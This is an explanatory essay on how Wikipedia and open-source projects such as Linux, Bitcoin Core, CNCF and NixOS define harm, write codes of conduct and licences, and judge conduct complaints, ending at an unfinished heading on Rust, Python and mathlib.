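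The side that lost the poll made the third argument. They held that a minority with a reasoned objection was owed a compromise, and that if the image were hidden, everyone else could still see it with one click. This has some force because Wikipedia claims to weigh arguments rather than count votes. The reply is that a right to a compromise rewards whoever objects longest, and would apply equally to people with worse objections. Hiding the image would also have solved only part of the problem. It would have protected curious readers who would rather not see the blots, but it would not have stopped people who came to cheat.

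### What the experiments found

After 2009 several psychologists did run the experiments, most of them on the cheat.

In one study, researchers recruited 50 people through parent–teacher associations, online message boards and graduate schools. Some read the Wikipedia article on the Rorschach test as it stood in April 2010, and the rest read something unrelated. All of them then took the test with instructions to "fake good", or appear as healthy as possible, and the researchers offered money as an incentive. Those who had read the article gave fewer answers overall but more of the common ones. They also scored higher on three measures of how well answers fit the blots, but these differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for the extra common answers. This suggests that readers gained mainly from the article's written list of common answers, whereas the editors had spent four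 years arguing about the pictures.

*How dangerous is Wikipedia?* reports a larger experiment in which each participant took the test twice, first normally and then while trying to look good. Before the second test, 44 of them studied Wikipedia material and 42 did not. Those who studied it gave fewer answers that distorted the shape of the blot, but the groups did not differ significantly on most other measures. Trying to look good had more effect than reading the material. In both groups, people gave fewer and simpler answers the second time, and their scores improved for handling emotion, coping and getting on with others. Carver (2013) had proposed in a thesis to test parents from the community, and expected the material to make them more guarded without affecting the variables that matter for judging a parent.

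*The Impact of Exposure to Internet-Based Information About the Rorschach* (Hartmann and Hartmann, 2014) compared 87 people: psychiatric outpatients who tried to appear healthy after internet coaching, outpatients who tried without coaching, and patients and non-patients who answered normally. Neither group that tried to appear healthy succeeded on the inkblot test. The coached patients gave limited answers, 57 per cent of which relied on the shape of the blot alone.

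The same patients took the MMPI-2, a questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, and both groups of fakers scored in the normal range. The questionnaire has scales for identifying people who present themselves too favourably, and one of them detected both groups. The Rorschach has no such scales, as Lunde notes, so it relies on being hard to fake.

*Incarcerated Violent Offenders' Ability to Avoid Revealing Their Potential for Violence* repeated the design with 63 prisoners. Again nobody who faked produced a healthy profile, coached or not. But the fakers kept aggressive images out of their answers, and on four measures of aggressive content they did not differ significantly from people who had committed no offence. This finding should worry a court most, because in Norway such tests can help decide whether a prisoner's violent tendencies have changed. The internet does not seem to have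 been responsible, since the prisoners without coaching did the same. Lunde, who worked on the same project and probably analysed many of the same prisoners, found that coaching affected the questionnaire more than the inkblots. He also judged the inkblot records of all the prison groups invalid, including those of prisoners who were not told to fake, which makes the comparisons less secure.

So the claim that publication would make the test meaningless looks much too strong, though a motivated and basically healthy person may gain a little from the article. The experiments were small and tested only deliberate deception, and people pretending in a laboratory have less at stake than a parent or a prisoner. The Register described psychologists' older fear that the blots work less well on anyone who has seen them before, but none of these experiments examined people who came across the plates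 by chance and later answered honestly. Hiding the image would have helped those people, so the case for the rejected compromise remains untested.

It is also unclear how much Wikipedia added to what was already available. Nicholson noted in *Answers to the Rorschach Test Revealed* that the images had been public for more than 30 years. In a 1995 survey that Lunde cites, most of the American lawyers and law students questioned thought a defence lawyer's duties included telling clients how to answer a psychological test. In February 2010 psychologists classified the top 88 results of two Google searches and judged that 19 per cent were a direct threat to the test's security. Some of the sites that gave away sensitive details belonged to psychologists. But by then the row had led newspapers to reprint blots, so the count can't be used to tell what someone determined to cheat would have found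 if Heilman had left the article alone.

### Images of Muhammad and the image filter

Wikipedia's article on Muhammad included illustrations from Persian and Ottoman manuscripts, and many Muslims hold that nobody should depict the Prophet. In early 2008, more than 100,000 people signed an online petition asking Wikipedia to remove the images. The signatories were experts on their own distress, which nobody seriously doubted and which needed no experiment to establish.

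Editors replied that Wikipedia does not censor itself for any one group, and that Muslim artists had made these pictures for Muslim patrons, so removing them would take one side of a disagreement within Islam. They also explained how readers could set their browsers or accounts to hide the images. The objectors' best answer is that a believer who looks up the Prophet's life has no reason to expect a portrait, and learns about the setting only after seeing one. By Feinberg's standard of how easily people can avoid an offence, hiding the pictures behind a click would have been a fair solution. Editors considered this and rejected it, as they had with the inkblot. It would not have satisfied believers who think it wrong that the pictures exist at all.

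The argument went on until the Arbitration Committee took the case. As usual, the arbitrators did not rule on the content. In 2012 they told editors to settle the matter in one structured discussion, and the pictures stayed.

Meanwhile, the Wikimedia Foundation had tried to solve this kind of problem with software. In May 2011 its board asked for a filter that would let readers hide kinds of images they did not want to see, such as sexual or violent ones, without changing what anyone else saw. That August about 24,000 people voted in what the Foundation called a referendum. The ballot did not ask whether they wanted the filter, but how important it was to offer one, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.7. On German Wikipedia, 86 per cent of voters in a separate poll opposed the filter, and the board withdrew its request in 2012.

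Supporters could fairly complain that the majority was refusing other people a choice that would not have affected its own members. The opponents' strongest objection was that volunteers would first have to label the images, deciding whether a war photograph or a painting of the crucifixion was "violent" and repeating that dispute for millions of files. A school or a government could then use the labels to block the images for everyone under its control. The filter would also have moved disputes over what counts as harm from the articles to the categories, where fewer people would be watching.

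### The kidnapping Wikipedia left out

In November 2008 the Taliban kidnapped David Rohde, a reporter for *The New York Times*, in Afghanistan, together with an Afghan journalist and their driver. The newspaper persuaded about 40 other news organisations not to report the kidnapping. Within days somebody without an account added it to Rohde's Wikipedia article, citing an Afghan news agency. A colleague of Rohde's deleted this, and the anonymous editor restored it. The *Times* asked Jimmy Wales for help, and for seven months a small group of administrators removed the news whenever it reappeared and locked the page several times. Rohde escaped in June 2009.

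In Rohde's case, the administrators accepted unpublished expert opinion of the kind that the inkblot editors refused. No published study showed that a line on Wikipedia would endanger a hostage. The newspaper's editors relied on Rohde's family, officials and specialists in kidnapping, most of whom thought publicity could make things worse.

The stakes explain some of the difference. Rohde was one named man who might die, and the news only had to be withheld until his captivity ended, whereas the psychologists wanted the inkblots withheld indefinitely to protect people nobody could identify. Wikipedia's text could also have made a real difference to Rohde, because the large newspapers were withholding the story. By the comparative account, publishing the inkblots on Wikipedia did less harm the more widely other people had already published them.

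The way the decision was made mattered at least as much. The administrators never held a vote or a request for comment, which would have spread the news. They could also rely on the living-persons policy, which already favoured removal by default. Wales admitted that he would have had a much harder time if a source Wikipedia regarded as reliable had reported the story. The psychologists and the petitioners had no such policy to rely on, so they had to persuade a majority of volunteers who did not share their fears.

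The secrecy also had a drawback. The anonymous editor was telling the truth and had cited a news agency, but the administrators treated the matter as poor sourcing and did not disclose their main reason. When the story came out, the editor returned to the page and pointed out, with some swearing, that the information had been correct.

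## How do open-source projects define harm in writing?

The administrators who kept David Rohde's kidnapping off Wikipedia could rely on a written policy, but the glibc developers had none when they argued about the joke. Other open-source projects had already begun to write rules about hurtful behaviour. *Code of Conduct Conversations in Open Source Software Projects on Github* (Li, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2021) looked at about 52,000 projects in January 2020 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found that about one in eight had a code of conduct.

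Projects usually copy their codes of conduct from a template. The best known is the Contributor Covenant, which the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2014. In 2021 she gave it to a nonprofit, the Organization for Ethical Source, which released version 3.0 in July 2025. Its adopters include Linux and nine of the ten largest open-source projects, according to the Organization for Ethical Source (2025).

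### What the Contributor Covenant forbids

Each version of the Covenant lists kinds of behaviour and adds a catch-all for anything else, but none defines harm. The table compares three versions, using copies that projects publish: a *Contributor Code of Conduct* (version 1.0.0), Symfony's *Code of Conduct* (2.1) and a *Contributor Covenant 3.0 Code of Conduct* (the newest).

| | Version 1.0.0 | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
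|---|---|---|---|
| Listed behaviour | Sexual language or imagery, derogatory comments, personal attacks, trolling, harassment, insults | Much the same, plus sexual advances, political attacks and publishing private information | Harassment, character attacks, stereotyping, sexualization, breaches of confidentiality, endangerment |
| Catch-all | "other unprofessional conduct" | Conduct that people could reasonably consider inappropriate "in a professional setting" | "other ways that threaten the well-being of our community" |
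| Scope | No statement | Community spaces, and elsewhere when someone officially represents the community | Same as 2.1 |
| Sanctions | Maintainers may reject contributions and remove people from the team | Four steps, from a private warning to a permanent ban | Four steps, with a note on repair at each |

Version 3.0 of the Contributor Covenant defines its terms, which earlier versions left to the reader. Harassment now means "violating explicitly expressed boundaries", or giving someone unnecessary personal attention after a clear request to stop. A moderator can apply this definition without judging anyone's distress, by finding the request in the log and checking what came after it. Wikipedia's editors similarly avoided having to judge suffering when they argued about press coverage instead. But a vile first message is not harassment under this wording, so the moderator has to treat it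 as a character attack or use the catch-all clause.

Under the catch-all clause in version 2.1, a moderator could ask what an ordinary workplace would tolerate, and an outsider could check the answer. The clause in version 3.0 refers instead to the community's well-being, which members know best but may disagree about. The change addresses one old complaint. When CoffeeScript, a programming language project, considered a different code, an opponent wrote that such rules "belong in a corporate workplace", and many contributors are volunteers.

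The code does not cover most of what members do outside the project. An insult from a personal social media account breaks it only if the author was speaking for the project. Version 2.1 was inconsistent about this, because its second enforcement step, a warning, could forbid an offender to contact the people involved anywhere, including on social media. A message could therefore break the terms of a warning even if it would not otherwise have broken the code. Version 3.0 replaces that step with a cooling-off period, which moderators may limit to particular channels or people.

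Its section on sanctions is now titled "Addressing and Repairing Harm". The Organization for Ethical Source links it to restorative justice, an approach in which offenders make amends and, where it is safe, return to the community. The text suggests that people who receive a warning apologize privately in writing, acknowledge responsibility or ask what the community expects. It suggests that people who are suspended meet the conditions for return and think about how to rejoin. It offers no way to repair the harm after a permanent ban.

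These are all steps for the offender to take. The section does not tell moderators to ask the injured person what would put things right, though it allows for a "mutually agreed upon resolution". Version 2.1 already let moderators request a public apology, so the aim is newer than the remedies. The ladder is also optional. One developer's *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct*, adapted from version 3.0, replaces it with a short list that runs from a private conversation to a ban.

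Eight volunteers spent 18 months on the new text, and all eight had to agree on every word, a stricter form of consensus than Wikipedia's. They consulted more than two dozen maintainers, moderators and other users of the code of conduct, one of whom wanted the text to make clear that moderators keep "discretionary powers" beyond it. Rynn Mancuso, one of the eight, told the Organization for Ethical Source that they drafted in a closed document partly because online groups had harassed them.

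Anyone can edit the Contributor Covenant template after adopting it, and newcomers then learn very little about a project's rules from the title. One project's *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct* lists sexualized language as acceptable, along with "occasional trolling or insulting comments that are not completely off-topic".

### A list of examples or a general standard

A list of banned behaviours lets people know in advance what they may not do, while a general standard such as "be respectful" leaves the decision until someone complains. When Linux adopted the Contributor Covenant in 2018, clemensg (2018), in *Code, conflict, and conduct*, asked why it named particular groups of people when a promise to "everyone" would do. mjg59, who had objected to the glibc joke as inconsiderate, replied that if a code doesn't name the behaviours that count as harassment, people argue that they aren't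 harassment. That is a good reason to list behaviours, but it doesn't explain why the Covenant names groups. According to the Covenant's FAQ, it does so to assure people who often face discrimination that they are welcome.

Li and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a developer titled a proposed code change "Sent all girls to factory". A moderator objected that such a title would discourage half the population from taking part. The developer asked what was degrading about women working in a factory, and explained that the title referred to getting a tool called factory_girl to work and drew on a German idiom. He then changed the title.

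The items listed in version 1.0.0 probably wouldn't prohibit the title. It isn't sexual, it doesn't attack anyone, and it is hard to call derogatory once the reader knows about the tool. The catch-all in version 2.1 could cover it, since a reasonable employer might well ask for a rewording.

The Linux kernel's old code used a general standard, under which it was unacceptable for anyone to feel "personally abused, threatened, or otherwise uncomfortable" because of the review process. Under that rule, one uncomfortable reader would be enough to establish harm, whatever the author meant, and without a complaint there would be nothing to decide. A list of banned behaviors protects authors from unpredictable complaints, but a general standard can also cover harmful writing that the list leaves out. Version 3.0 of the Contributor Covenant warns that people may misread words because of culture or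 native language, and accepts that not every conflict is a violation, so a moderator can ask for a new title without finding anyone guilty.

### Linux replaces its "Code of Conflict"

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, review one another's work by email, often harshly. Their *Code of Conflict*, adopted in 2015, told contributors to expect criticism, which it credited with producing "the most robust operating system kernel ever". Anyone who felt abused could write to the Technical Advisory Board, an elected group of developers, which would do its best to resolve the matter. The code also asked reviewers to stay civil and remember a line from the film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, "Be excellent to each other."

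On 16 September 2018 the project replaced this with a code based on the Covenant. The developers who signed the change wrote that the old text had not produced civility and that explicit guidelines had worked elsewhere. The same day, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said he was taking a break to work on his behaviour. In an email quoted in The Register's *Linux kernel's Torvalds* (2018), he called his attacks on colleagues "unprofessional and uncalled for" and apologised to people he had hurt and possibly driven out of kernel development.

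One opponent, Michael Woods, told Torvalds that the old code was "perfectly fine" and that the new one handed control to "a social justice initiative that has no interest in the kernel's core function". Joe Perches objected to the procedure, saying the developers should have discussed the change in public first. Dave Airlie asked those who had signed the change for a report, according to *Dave Airlie* (2018), a summary of the maintainers' discussion. The procedural complaint is hard to answer, because a rule about how people treat one another needs their cooperation more than most rules do. The argument for the old code was that it warned newcomers honestly about blunt review without exposing reviewers to complaints about every harsh remark.

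Pavel Snajdr, whose organisation builds on Linux, welcomed the new text. In a message that Eric Biederman quoted, he wrote that it was a guarantee for his members that "we won't be laughed out of the room". This benefits people who are still deciding whether to post, even if no one ever files a complaint.

Corbet (2018), who had signed the change himself, wrote in *Code, conflict, and conduct* that less might change "than many expect or fear". Five weeks later Kroah-Hartman (2018), in *Code of Conduct Interpretation*, proposed a document explaining how the kernel project would interpret its new code of conduct. Today's version of that document protects much of what opponents of the code feared losing. Rejecting a contribution or expecting expertise does not violate the code. Offensive text that predates the code is not a violation either, but anyone may treat it as a bug and send a fix. If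 glibc had used these rules, removing the joke would have been an ordinary edit, with nobody accused of a violation.

Most complaints to the Linux kernel's conduct committee come from people who misunderstand how development works and who has the authority to accept changes. After a breach of the code of conduct, the committee first seeks amends, then a public apology, and only then a ban of up to one development cycle (about ten weeks).

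### Bitcoin Core and the fear of abuse

Bitcoin Core is the program that most computers on the Bitcoin network run. In February 2024 one of its maintainers reopened the question of whether the project should have a code of conduct (achow101, 2024, *Consideration of a Code of Conduct and/or written rules for moderation*). Moderators were removing only obvious spam because nobody had told them what else to act on.

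The opponents' main worry was subjectivity. One quoted a blogger's warning that people can "choose to be offended by things they don't like" and then demand punishment for those who disagree with them. Another repeated a warning from the previous debate that a code "will be more likely to be used against you" than to encourage diplomacy. A third participant soon illustrated this risk by seriously asking whether a code would let him report and ban a man who had sent him lawyers' letters.

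The contributor ajtowns wanted more active moderation but no code of conduct. He thought that trying to specify good behaviour "just encourages lawyer-style parsing of the terms", while generalities such as "be excellent to each other" don't help people who want guidance. This objection is more serious than the fear of bad faith because it applies even if everyone is honest.

Defenders answered that moderators already made subjective decisions. TheBlueMatt wrote that without a formal process, "the same conversations happen in back rooms instead". The maintainer glozow said that accusations of censorship had made moderators "too scared to act", so agreed guidelines would protect them too. And achow101 replied that the project could amend the text if someone exploited it.

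The Contributor Covenant argues that a maintainer without a code can expel anyone for any reason, and that a code makes such abuse less acceptable. It also says that a code gives outsiders no authority, whatever pressure they apply. Both points are sound, but they address the fear of outsiders better than the fear of maintainers. If people don't trust their maintainers to be fair, the Covenant advises them to consider not taking part.

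Moderators had limited the discussion to project members and hid several comments from others as off-topic. They were applying a rule that achow101 had posted at the start, and one of the hidden comments supported a code of conduct. An opponent still took the moderators' actions as proof that moderation needed no code of conduct.

Two compromises had emerged by early March. The developer Sjors suggested a very short list of banned behaviour, such as spam and personal attacks, to "expand … as new bad things happen". ajtowns proposed "Moderation Guidelines" that would describe how moderators behave instead of how everyone should. Even the man who had asked about the lawyers' letters called that reasonable, though he wanted all the records to be public. Under such guidelines, a dispute over a hidden comment would be about whether the moderator had followed the guidelines, and no one would have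 to show that the comment did harm.

### What studies of GitHub have found

Li and colleagues examined a random sample of 400 GitHub discussions that mentioned a code of conduct. In 36 of them, someone cited the code to correct another person's behaviour, most often an aggressive tone. Maintainers had to guess at intentions, especially when people were writing in a second language. In one project, a moderator warned a user to be careful with the word "unacceptable", and the user edited it out. In another, a maintainer announced that further duplicate bug reports would violate the code of conduct, which did not mention duplicates.

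Bystanders seldom objected, but when they did, the argument could grow quickly. In December 2019 the developers of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, put a Santa hat on the settings icon. A user called it "almost equally offensive as a swastika". The team treated that one person's distress as enough to establish that the hat was harmful, and promptly replaced it with a snowflake. Many other users protested that nobody had asked them, and a maintainer admitted that removing the hat so fast had been a mistake.

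Researchers don't agree on what to count as harm either. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) defines toxicity as behaviour "likely to make someone leave", incivility more broadly as any needlessly disrespectful tone, and destructive criticism as needlessly harsh feedback on someone's code. The review comment "this is rubbish, start again" is uncivil and destructive, but toxic only if it is likely to drive the author away. Some researchers count insults that people aim at themselves as toxic, while Sarker and colleagues count them only if they contain profanity.

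Definitions of toxicity can also differ between studies that share an author. In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, Imran and Sarker (2025) counted abuse of software as toxic, including a complaint about a "shameful destructive bug". In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) separated hostility towards people from strong language about code, and asked whether a reasonable contributor could feel unwelcome.

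By that measure, toxicity is rare. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to label 124,757 conversations from January 2024 to January 2025, then checked by hand those it was most likely to have mislabelled. They found 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76 per cent. An earlier study reported about 0.6 per cent, but the methods differ too much for the two figures to show a rise.

Maintainers seldom cite a code of conduct even when a discussion turns toxic. Imran and Sarker read 81 toxic bug-report threads from 2024, and maintainers enforced a code in only three. All the projects either had a code or locked heated discussions, so they had some form of moderation. The true figure may be higher, because the Covenant tells moderators to act in private and the researchers could see only public threads. Outsiders wrote the first toxic comment in 56 of the 81 threads, and someone who has come only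 to complain about a bug has little to lose from a warning.

Toxicity was more common in projects with weaker governance. In the 21 projects with few discussions but a high share of toxic ones, a median of one administrator took part in toxic discussions, compared with 23 in busy projects with little toxicity. Rahman and colleagues do not show that governance caused the difference in toxicity. A few toxic threads can produce a high rate in a small project, and small projects have few administrators.

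Their other finding gives the Bitcoin Core sceptics some support. Of the 16 people who had taken part in at least ten toxic conversations, 15 were administrators. All 15 had moderated others and written toxic comments, sometimes in the same message. They are an extreme group, and administrators are present in more arguments than anyone else, but a code that leaves every judgement to the maintainers offers little protection against toxic maintainers.

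There is less evidence on whether codes prevent harm. In 2021 Li and colleagues knew of no study showing that a code attracts newcomers. The Organization for Ethical Source has published a moderator's account of a mailing list whose several hundred members had argued for weeks over one person's behaviour. After they adopted the Covenant, they resolved the next episode in a week. This is a single account from the Covenant's own publisher, but it suggests that a code helps more by giving a moderator agreed grounds to act than by defining harm.

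### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A code of conduct covers how contributors treat one another, not what strangers do with the finished program. Disputes over both arose in August 2018 at Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript code. One of its maintainers, angry at companies that worked for the US immigration agency ICE, changed Lerna's licence to forbid them to use it. The project soon reversed the change. He had also called people at one of the companies, Palantir, "human garbage", and the other maintainers removed him for insulting language. A critic accused them of "maintenance cowardice" for avoiding the political question. Under the code of conduct, they could rule on the insult without deciding whether Palantir's work was harmful. They later rewrote the code of conduct to be "less vague, less interpretive, and more structured".

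A licence gives other people legal permission to copy and change a program. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions that a licence must meet to count as open source. The fifth bars discrimination against people or groups, and the sixth bars restrictions on using the program in any particular field, such as business or genetic research.

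Ehmke's Hippocratic License, published in 2019, conflicts with both. An early version forbade uses that knowingly harm people's physical, mental, economic or general well-being in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative said it was not an open-source licence. Ehmke and her supporters argue that developers who give away their work should not have to see it used for abuses that local law permits. Richard Stallman had argued against any such condition years earlier, because he thought it would stop few wrongdoers and that bans from many authors would accumulate in any system built from many programs.

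Vague wording does more damage in a licence than in a code of conduct. A moderator who misjudges a comment can ask its author what he meant and restore it the next day. A company's lawyer who reads "general well-being" in a licence has nobody to ask before a court rules, so careful companies may avoid the program and others may ignore the condition. The reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights narrows the question, but the Declaration's articles are also broad.

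BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released a large language model called BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that lists 13 banned uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a version of it must pass on the bans. Some bans depend on purpose, such as the ban on spreading false information in order to harm others. Others exclude an activity altogether, including giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. Banning an activity outright makes a breach easier to recognise, but it also rules out uses that do no harm. For example, a clinic with no specialist breaks the licence by asking BLOOM to explain a test result, even if the explanation is correct.

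## Who decides conduct cases in open-source projects, and why do the arrangements break down?

Open-source projects have to judge code-of-conduct complaints themselves, whereas a company that breaks a licence such as BLOOM's may end up in court. In a small project the maintainers usually judge complaints, even if one of them is the subject. Larger projects often have a conduct committee, and then need a way to handle complaints about the committee itself. Robertson (2026), in *Five of 13 open source projects say who hears a conduct complaint*, found that eight of the 13 name a route for complaints about the people who enforce the code, and five name one for complaints about those at the top. Her sample consists of projects that WordPress, the website software, depends on or resembles (Robertson, 2026, *Which open source projects does Merge Conflicts compare, and why these?*), so it leaves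 out Python, Rust and Kubernetes.

### From complaint to ruling

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation looks after Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) and related projects. Its published case summaries are detailed enough for readers to follow a complaint through every stage.

Some cases end at the first report. An attendee at CNCF's European conference in 2024 complained of unwanted romantic and sexual attention from several people, but did not want to take part in an investigation and gave no names, so the committee had nobody to investigate. Someone else reported sexually suggestive remarks at the same event and asked to stay anonymous. Only the committee member who took the report and CNCF's ombudsperson, who investigates complaints, knew who the reporter was, and the other members saw the evidence without the name.

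Committee members with a stake in the outcome step aside before a decision. In a case that began in late 2023, a few weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October, a community member advertised a gathering alongside a CNCF conference in words that some colleagues considered harmful and inflammatory. The organiser changed the text when people raised concerns. Several community members also attacked the organiser on social media, and the committee received complaints about those posts too. All CNCF staff withdrew from the decision and left it to volunteers.

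The wording was on record, so the dispute was over whether it counted as harm. The volunteers ruled that it was inappropriate in a professional setting and had made many people anxious about attending. They also ruled against critics who had called on the employer to fire the organiser, assumed bad intentions without evidence, or written something a reader could take as a physical threat. Encouraging others to pile on was also a violation, but courteous disagreement was not. The committee asked everyone at fault to be more careful. It took no further action at that stage, partly because so many members were grieving.

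In the case of the suggestive remarks, the facts were disputed. The accused person denied making the remarks, and there were no witnesses. The committee reached no finding, but it sent the accused a written notice that sexual comments are inappropriate in professional settings. The person who heard the remarks had originally asked for no more than that, but later wanted something more severe.

Sanctions usually start small. In 2025 the committee warned a maintainer over a pattern of uncollaborative communication and required them to take a communication course. The maintainer refused, and more reports came in. The committee then barred the maintainer from the community, including the project's code and meetings, for four months and made the course a condition of return.

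A losing party can appeal on limited grounds. In 2026 someone complained about how a project's leaders had enforced their election rules and ruled on a candidate's eligibility. The project's own conduct committee found no violation, and the complainant appealed to CNCF, alleging conflicts of interest and a failure to consider comparable cases. The CNCF committee confirmed that everyone with a possible conflict had stepped aside and that the project's committee had already considered all the evidence, then closed the appeal.

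### Complaints that a code does not cover

CNCF also held that its code of conduct does not cover election rules unless leaders enforce them in a harassing or discriminatory way. Of the 12 complaints in its 2026 figures, seven were out of scope and four involved violations. It closed an earlier complaint because the complaint concerned work done outside its communities.

Conduct committees can consider a person's role as well as where they acted. When a CNCF Ambassador, a volunteer who represents the foundation, posted a political cartoon on LinkedIn that the committee found derogatory, the committee got the post removed and obtained an apology. An ordinary member might have had more freedom.

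Limits like these keep a conduct committee from having to review every dispute about how a project is run. But someone who believes that a project's leaders are using their powers to punish them may have to take the complaint back to those leaders. CNCF sent the election complainant back to the project's leadership and offered the ombudsperson's help. In 2024, after finding no violation of the code, it referred a former project member's allegations of retaliation to its technical committee.

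According to postmarketOS's *Transparency reports*, the conduct team of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, heard in 2026 that someone was attacking team members in heavy language and discouraging people from contributing. The team decided that it had no power to punish this and asked a neutral outsider to arrange a conversation, but the person accused declined. The outsider's feedback led the team to publish clearer guidance on where its code of conduct applies.

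### What confidentiality costs

Some published summaries of conduct cases say little about what the offender did. Django, a project that makes software for building websites, received four conduct reports in 2025. One published summary describes "repeated behavior across several platforms that discouraged participation and created problems for others". The project's conduct group recommended suspension from all relevant platforms, but readers can't tell from the summary what specific behavior would lead to the same penalty.

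It is hard to use a ruling as a precedent for similar cases when its summary leaves out the facts. In 2025 CNCF received complaints that a community leader's communication "lacked empathy, kindness, and collaborative engagement", and found no violation. Later that year it summarised another leader's conduct in the same words and issued a formal warning. The facts may well have differed, but the summaries don't include them. CNCF also didn't publish the wording of the 2023 event description, so other organisers know the test but can't see what wording failed it.

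Moderators have good reasons to keep the details of conduct cases private. People who report misconduct may fear reprisals, and in a small community a few details can identify them. A moderator of the Linux distribution NixOS wrote in *A statement from members of the moderation team*, a thread on the project's forum, that privacy also avoids shaming people and lets everyone speak frankly. Someone in the thread suggested releasing redacted details after about 12 months, when tempers had cooled. Those details would help guide decisions in later cases, though people who were there could still recognize those involved.

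CNCF has sometimes avoided the problem by turning a complaint into a rule. In 2023 someone objected to exhibitors displaying national flags in support of one side in a war. The committee worked with the events team to add a rule against using booths for political causes. Exhibitors can now read the rule without learning anything about the person who complained.

### Five moderators resign from NixOS

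Nix is a program that installs and configures software, and NixOS is the operating system built around it. Volunteers moderated the project's forum, chat rooms and code pages. The moderation team's rules required several moderators to take part in any significant decision. Moderators told a suspended person the reason privately and recorded the suspension, but not the reason, in a public log. Trusted community members could ask for the reason. The team had also announced that its code of conduct was a set of guidelines, not an exhaustive list, and that the community could give the team new instructions through written proposals.

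In 2024 an assembly of contributors wrote a constitution that put an elected steering committee of seven in charge. In September 2025, about a year after the committee took office, five of the seven moderators resigned.

In *A statement from members of the moderation team*, five NixOS moderators accused the committee of stalling some decisions, subverting others and pressing them to act against particular people and topics. They said it had tried to remove moderators without justification and to install one of its own choosing. They wrote that it first suggested the candidate as a way to bring "diversity of opinion" and "tension" to the team, and later ordered the appointment. They called on the whole committee to resign.

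Two committee members replied, speaking only for themselves. One, who posts as roberth, wrote that the committee had wanted fair moderation but kept seeing decisions based on "opinions and interpersonal tradeoffs" instead of the code of conduct. The other agreed, and neither resigned.

Later in the thread, Roberth argued that detailed logs would seriously compromise people's privacy, so voters cannot supervise moderators directly and the committee they elect has to do it for them. Roberth said some moderators had resisted any such accountability, and confirmed that the committee had removed one moderator, citing an unwillingness to work with it and some of the team's decisions or failures to decide. Roberth also admitted that the committee had communicated badly with the public, especially about one member's new job at a controversial company.

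A moderator replied that a procedure for discussing decisions with outsiders already existed, and that the committee had never used it. Another participant, who had helped write the constitution and worked to keep the moderation team going, denied that enforcement had been inconsistent. This participant argued that not every violation needs the same response, and that talking to someone first usually works better than punishing them.

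The two sides disagreed partly about the purpose of a code of conduct. The moderators had always treated theirs as a guide to judgement, so they could reach a sound decision even when the conduct matched no listed offence. Roberth wanted decisions that an overseer could trace to the text. Outsiders could not check whether the moderators had judged well, because the public log omitted the remark that led to each suspension, where and when it was made, and which part of the code it broke. One critic in the thread listed these gaps and asked why the moderators dodged accountability.

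### Why the constitution did not settle it

Under NixOS's *Nix Governance Constitution*, the steering committee may take back any authority it has delegated, even from a team that is older than the constitution. It also makes the rules for project spaces and can ban people from the whole project. Voters cannot remove a committee member, which takes two thirds of the committee, or call an early election for every seat, which takes a majority of it. Anyone who thinks the committee is interfering with moderators has to persuade the committee or wait for the next election.

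One argument for independent moderators comes from the voting rules. Contributors who are banned when the organisers publish the voter list cannot vote, so a committee that controlled individual bans would have some control over who elects it. But unelected moderators who choose their colleagues and keep their reasons private would have the same power over the electorate, and voters could not remove them. Roberth asked whether the five really wanted an elected body to answer to an unelected one.

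The constitution made the committee the highest authority but did not specify when it could review a case, what reasons it had to give for removing a moderator, or who would hear a moderator's complaint of interference. The drafter who defended the moderators wrote of having given the committee oversight of them in the hope of persuading it that they needed autonomy.

K900, one of the five who had resigned, won a seat in the November 2025 election. According to a forum user's count in *Results for the second Nix Steering Committee election 2025*, 99 voters ranked K900 first and 40 ranked the next candidate first, though most voters put someone other than K900 first.

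### Rebuilding the team

In *(Initial) Proposal to rebuild the moderation team* (2025), on the blog luj.fr, a new committee member argued that the committee should not choose moderators itself, because it had little moderation experience and would end up arguing about each candidate's politics. The proposal included a meeting every six months at which moderators would describe general trends without discussing individual cases. On 8 December the committee approved a revised plan by five votes to one, according to luj.fr's *(Updated) Proposal to rebuild the moderation team* (2026). Under that plan, former moderators would moderate for a few months, recruit a permanent team and agree with the committee on how oversight should work.

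The Nix Steering Committee promised in *Re-establishing Moderation and Building a Path Forward* not to intervene in daily moderation in the meantime. Either side could end the arrangement if it thought agreement was impossible. The interim team did not take over until April 2026. In the replies to the committee's *Announcement of the Community Team Bootstrap Group*, a user thanked one remaining moderator for moderating alone for more than six months. The committee moved the deadline from April to August.

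Christina Emilie Sørensen, the member who had voted against the plan, withdrew from the process that June over its draft rules for appeals. As Sørensen (2026) explains in *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process*, a banned person would need two people with permission to change the project's code to vouch that the ban was a mistake, or only one if they had ever held that permission themselves. The accused might never see the whole case against them. If the committee did nothing for three months, the appeal would fail.

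As she describes it, the argument for strict conditions was that nearly everyone protests a ban, and the committee would otherwise spend its time reopening old cases. She objected that newcomers, who know nobody with power, would find it hardest to appeal. Her complaint about the three months is about the default rule. Wikipedia's arbitrators had favoured leaving material out while editors argued, because it was easy to put back. A banned NixOS contributor can come back too, but may have missed an election by then, and only that person bears the consequences of the committee's delay.

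In August 2026 the Nixpkgs core team, which had coordinated the project's software collection, became the second team to give up. In *The Nixpkgs core team has disbanded*, it blamed exhaustion and a committee that it said micromanaged teams but was slow to answer them. It listed moderation among the areas where progress was slow. John Ericson, a committee member, called the charge of micromanagement "objectively false", according to Linuxiac's *Nixpkgs Core Team Dissolves, Leaving Governance Duties Without a Direct Owner*. The rebuilding plan's author largely accepted the core team's criticism. According to luj.fr's *Steering Committee Report* (9 August 2026), the work on moderation was "not progressing" because members treated the plan as its author's problem once they had voted for it.

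### Rust, Python and mathlib

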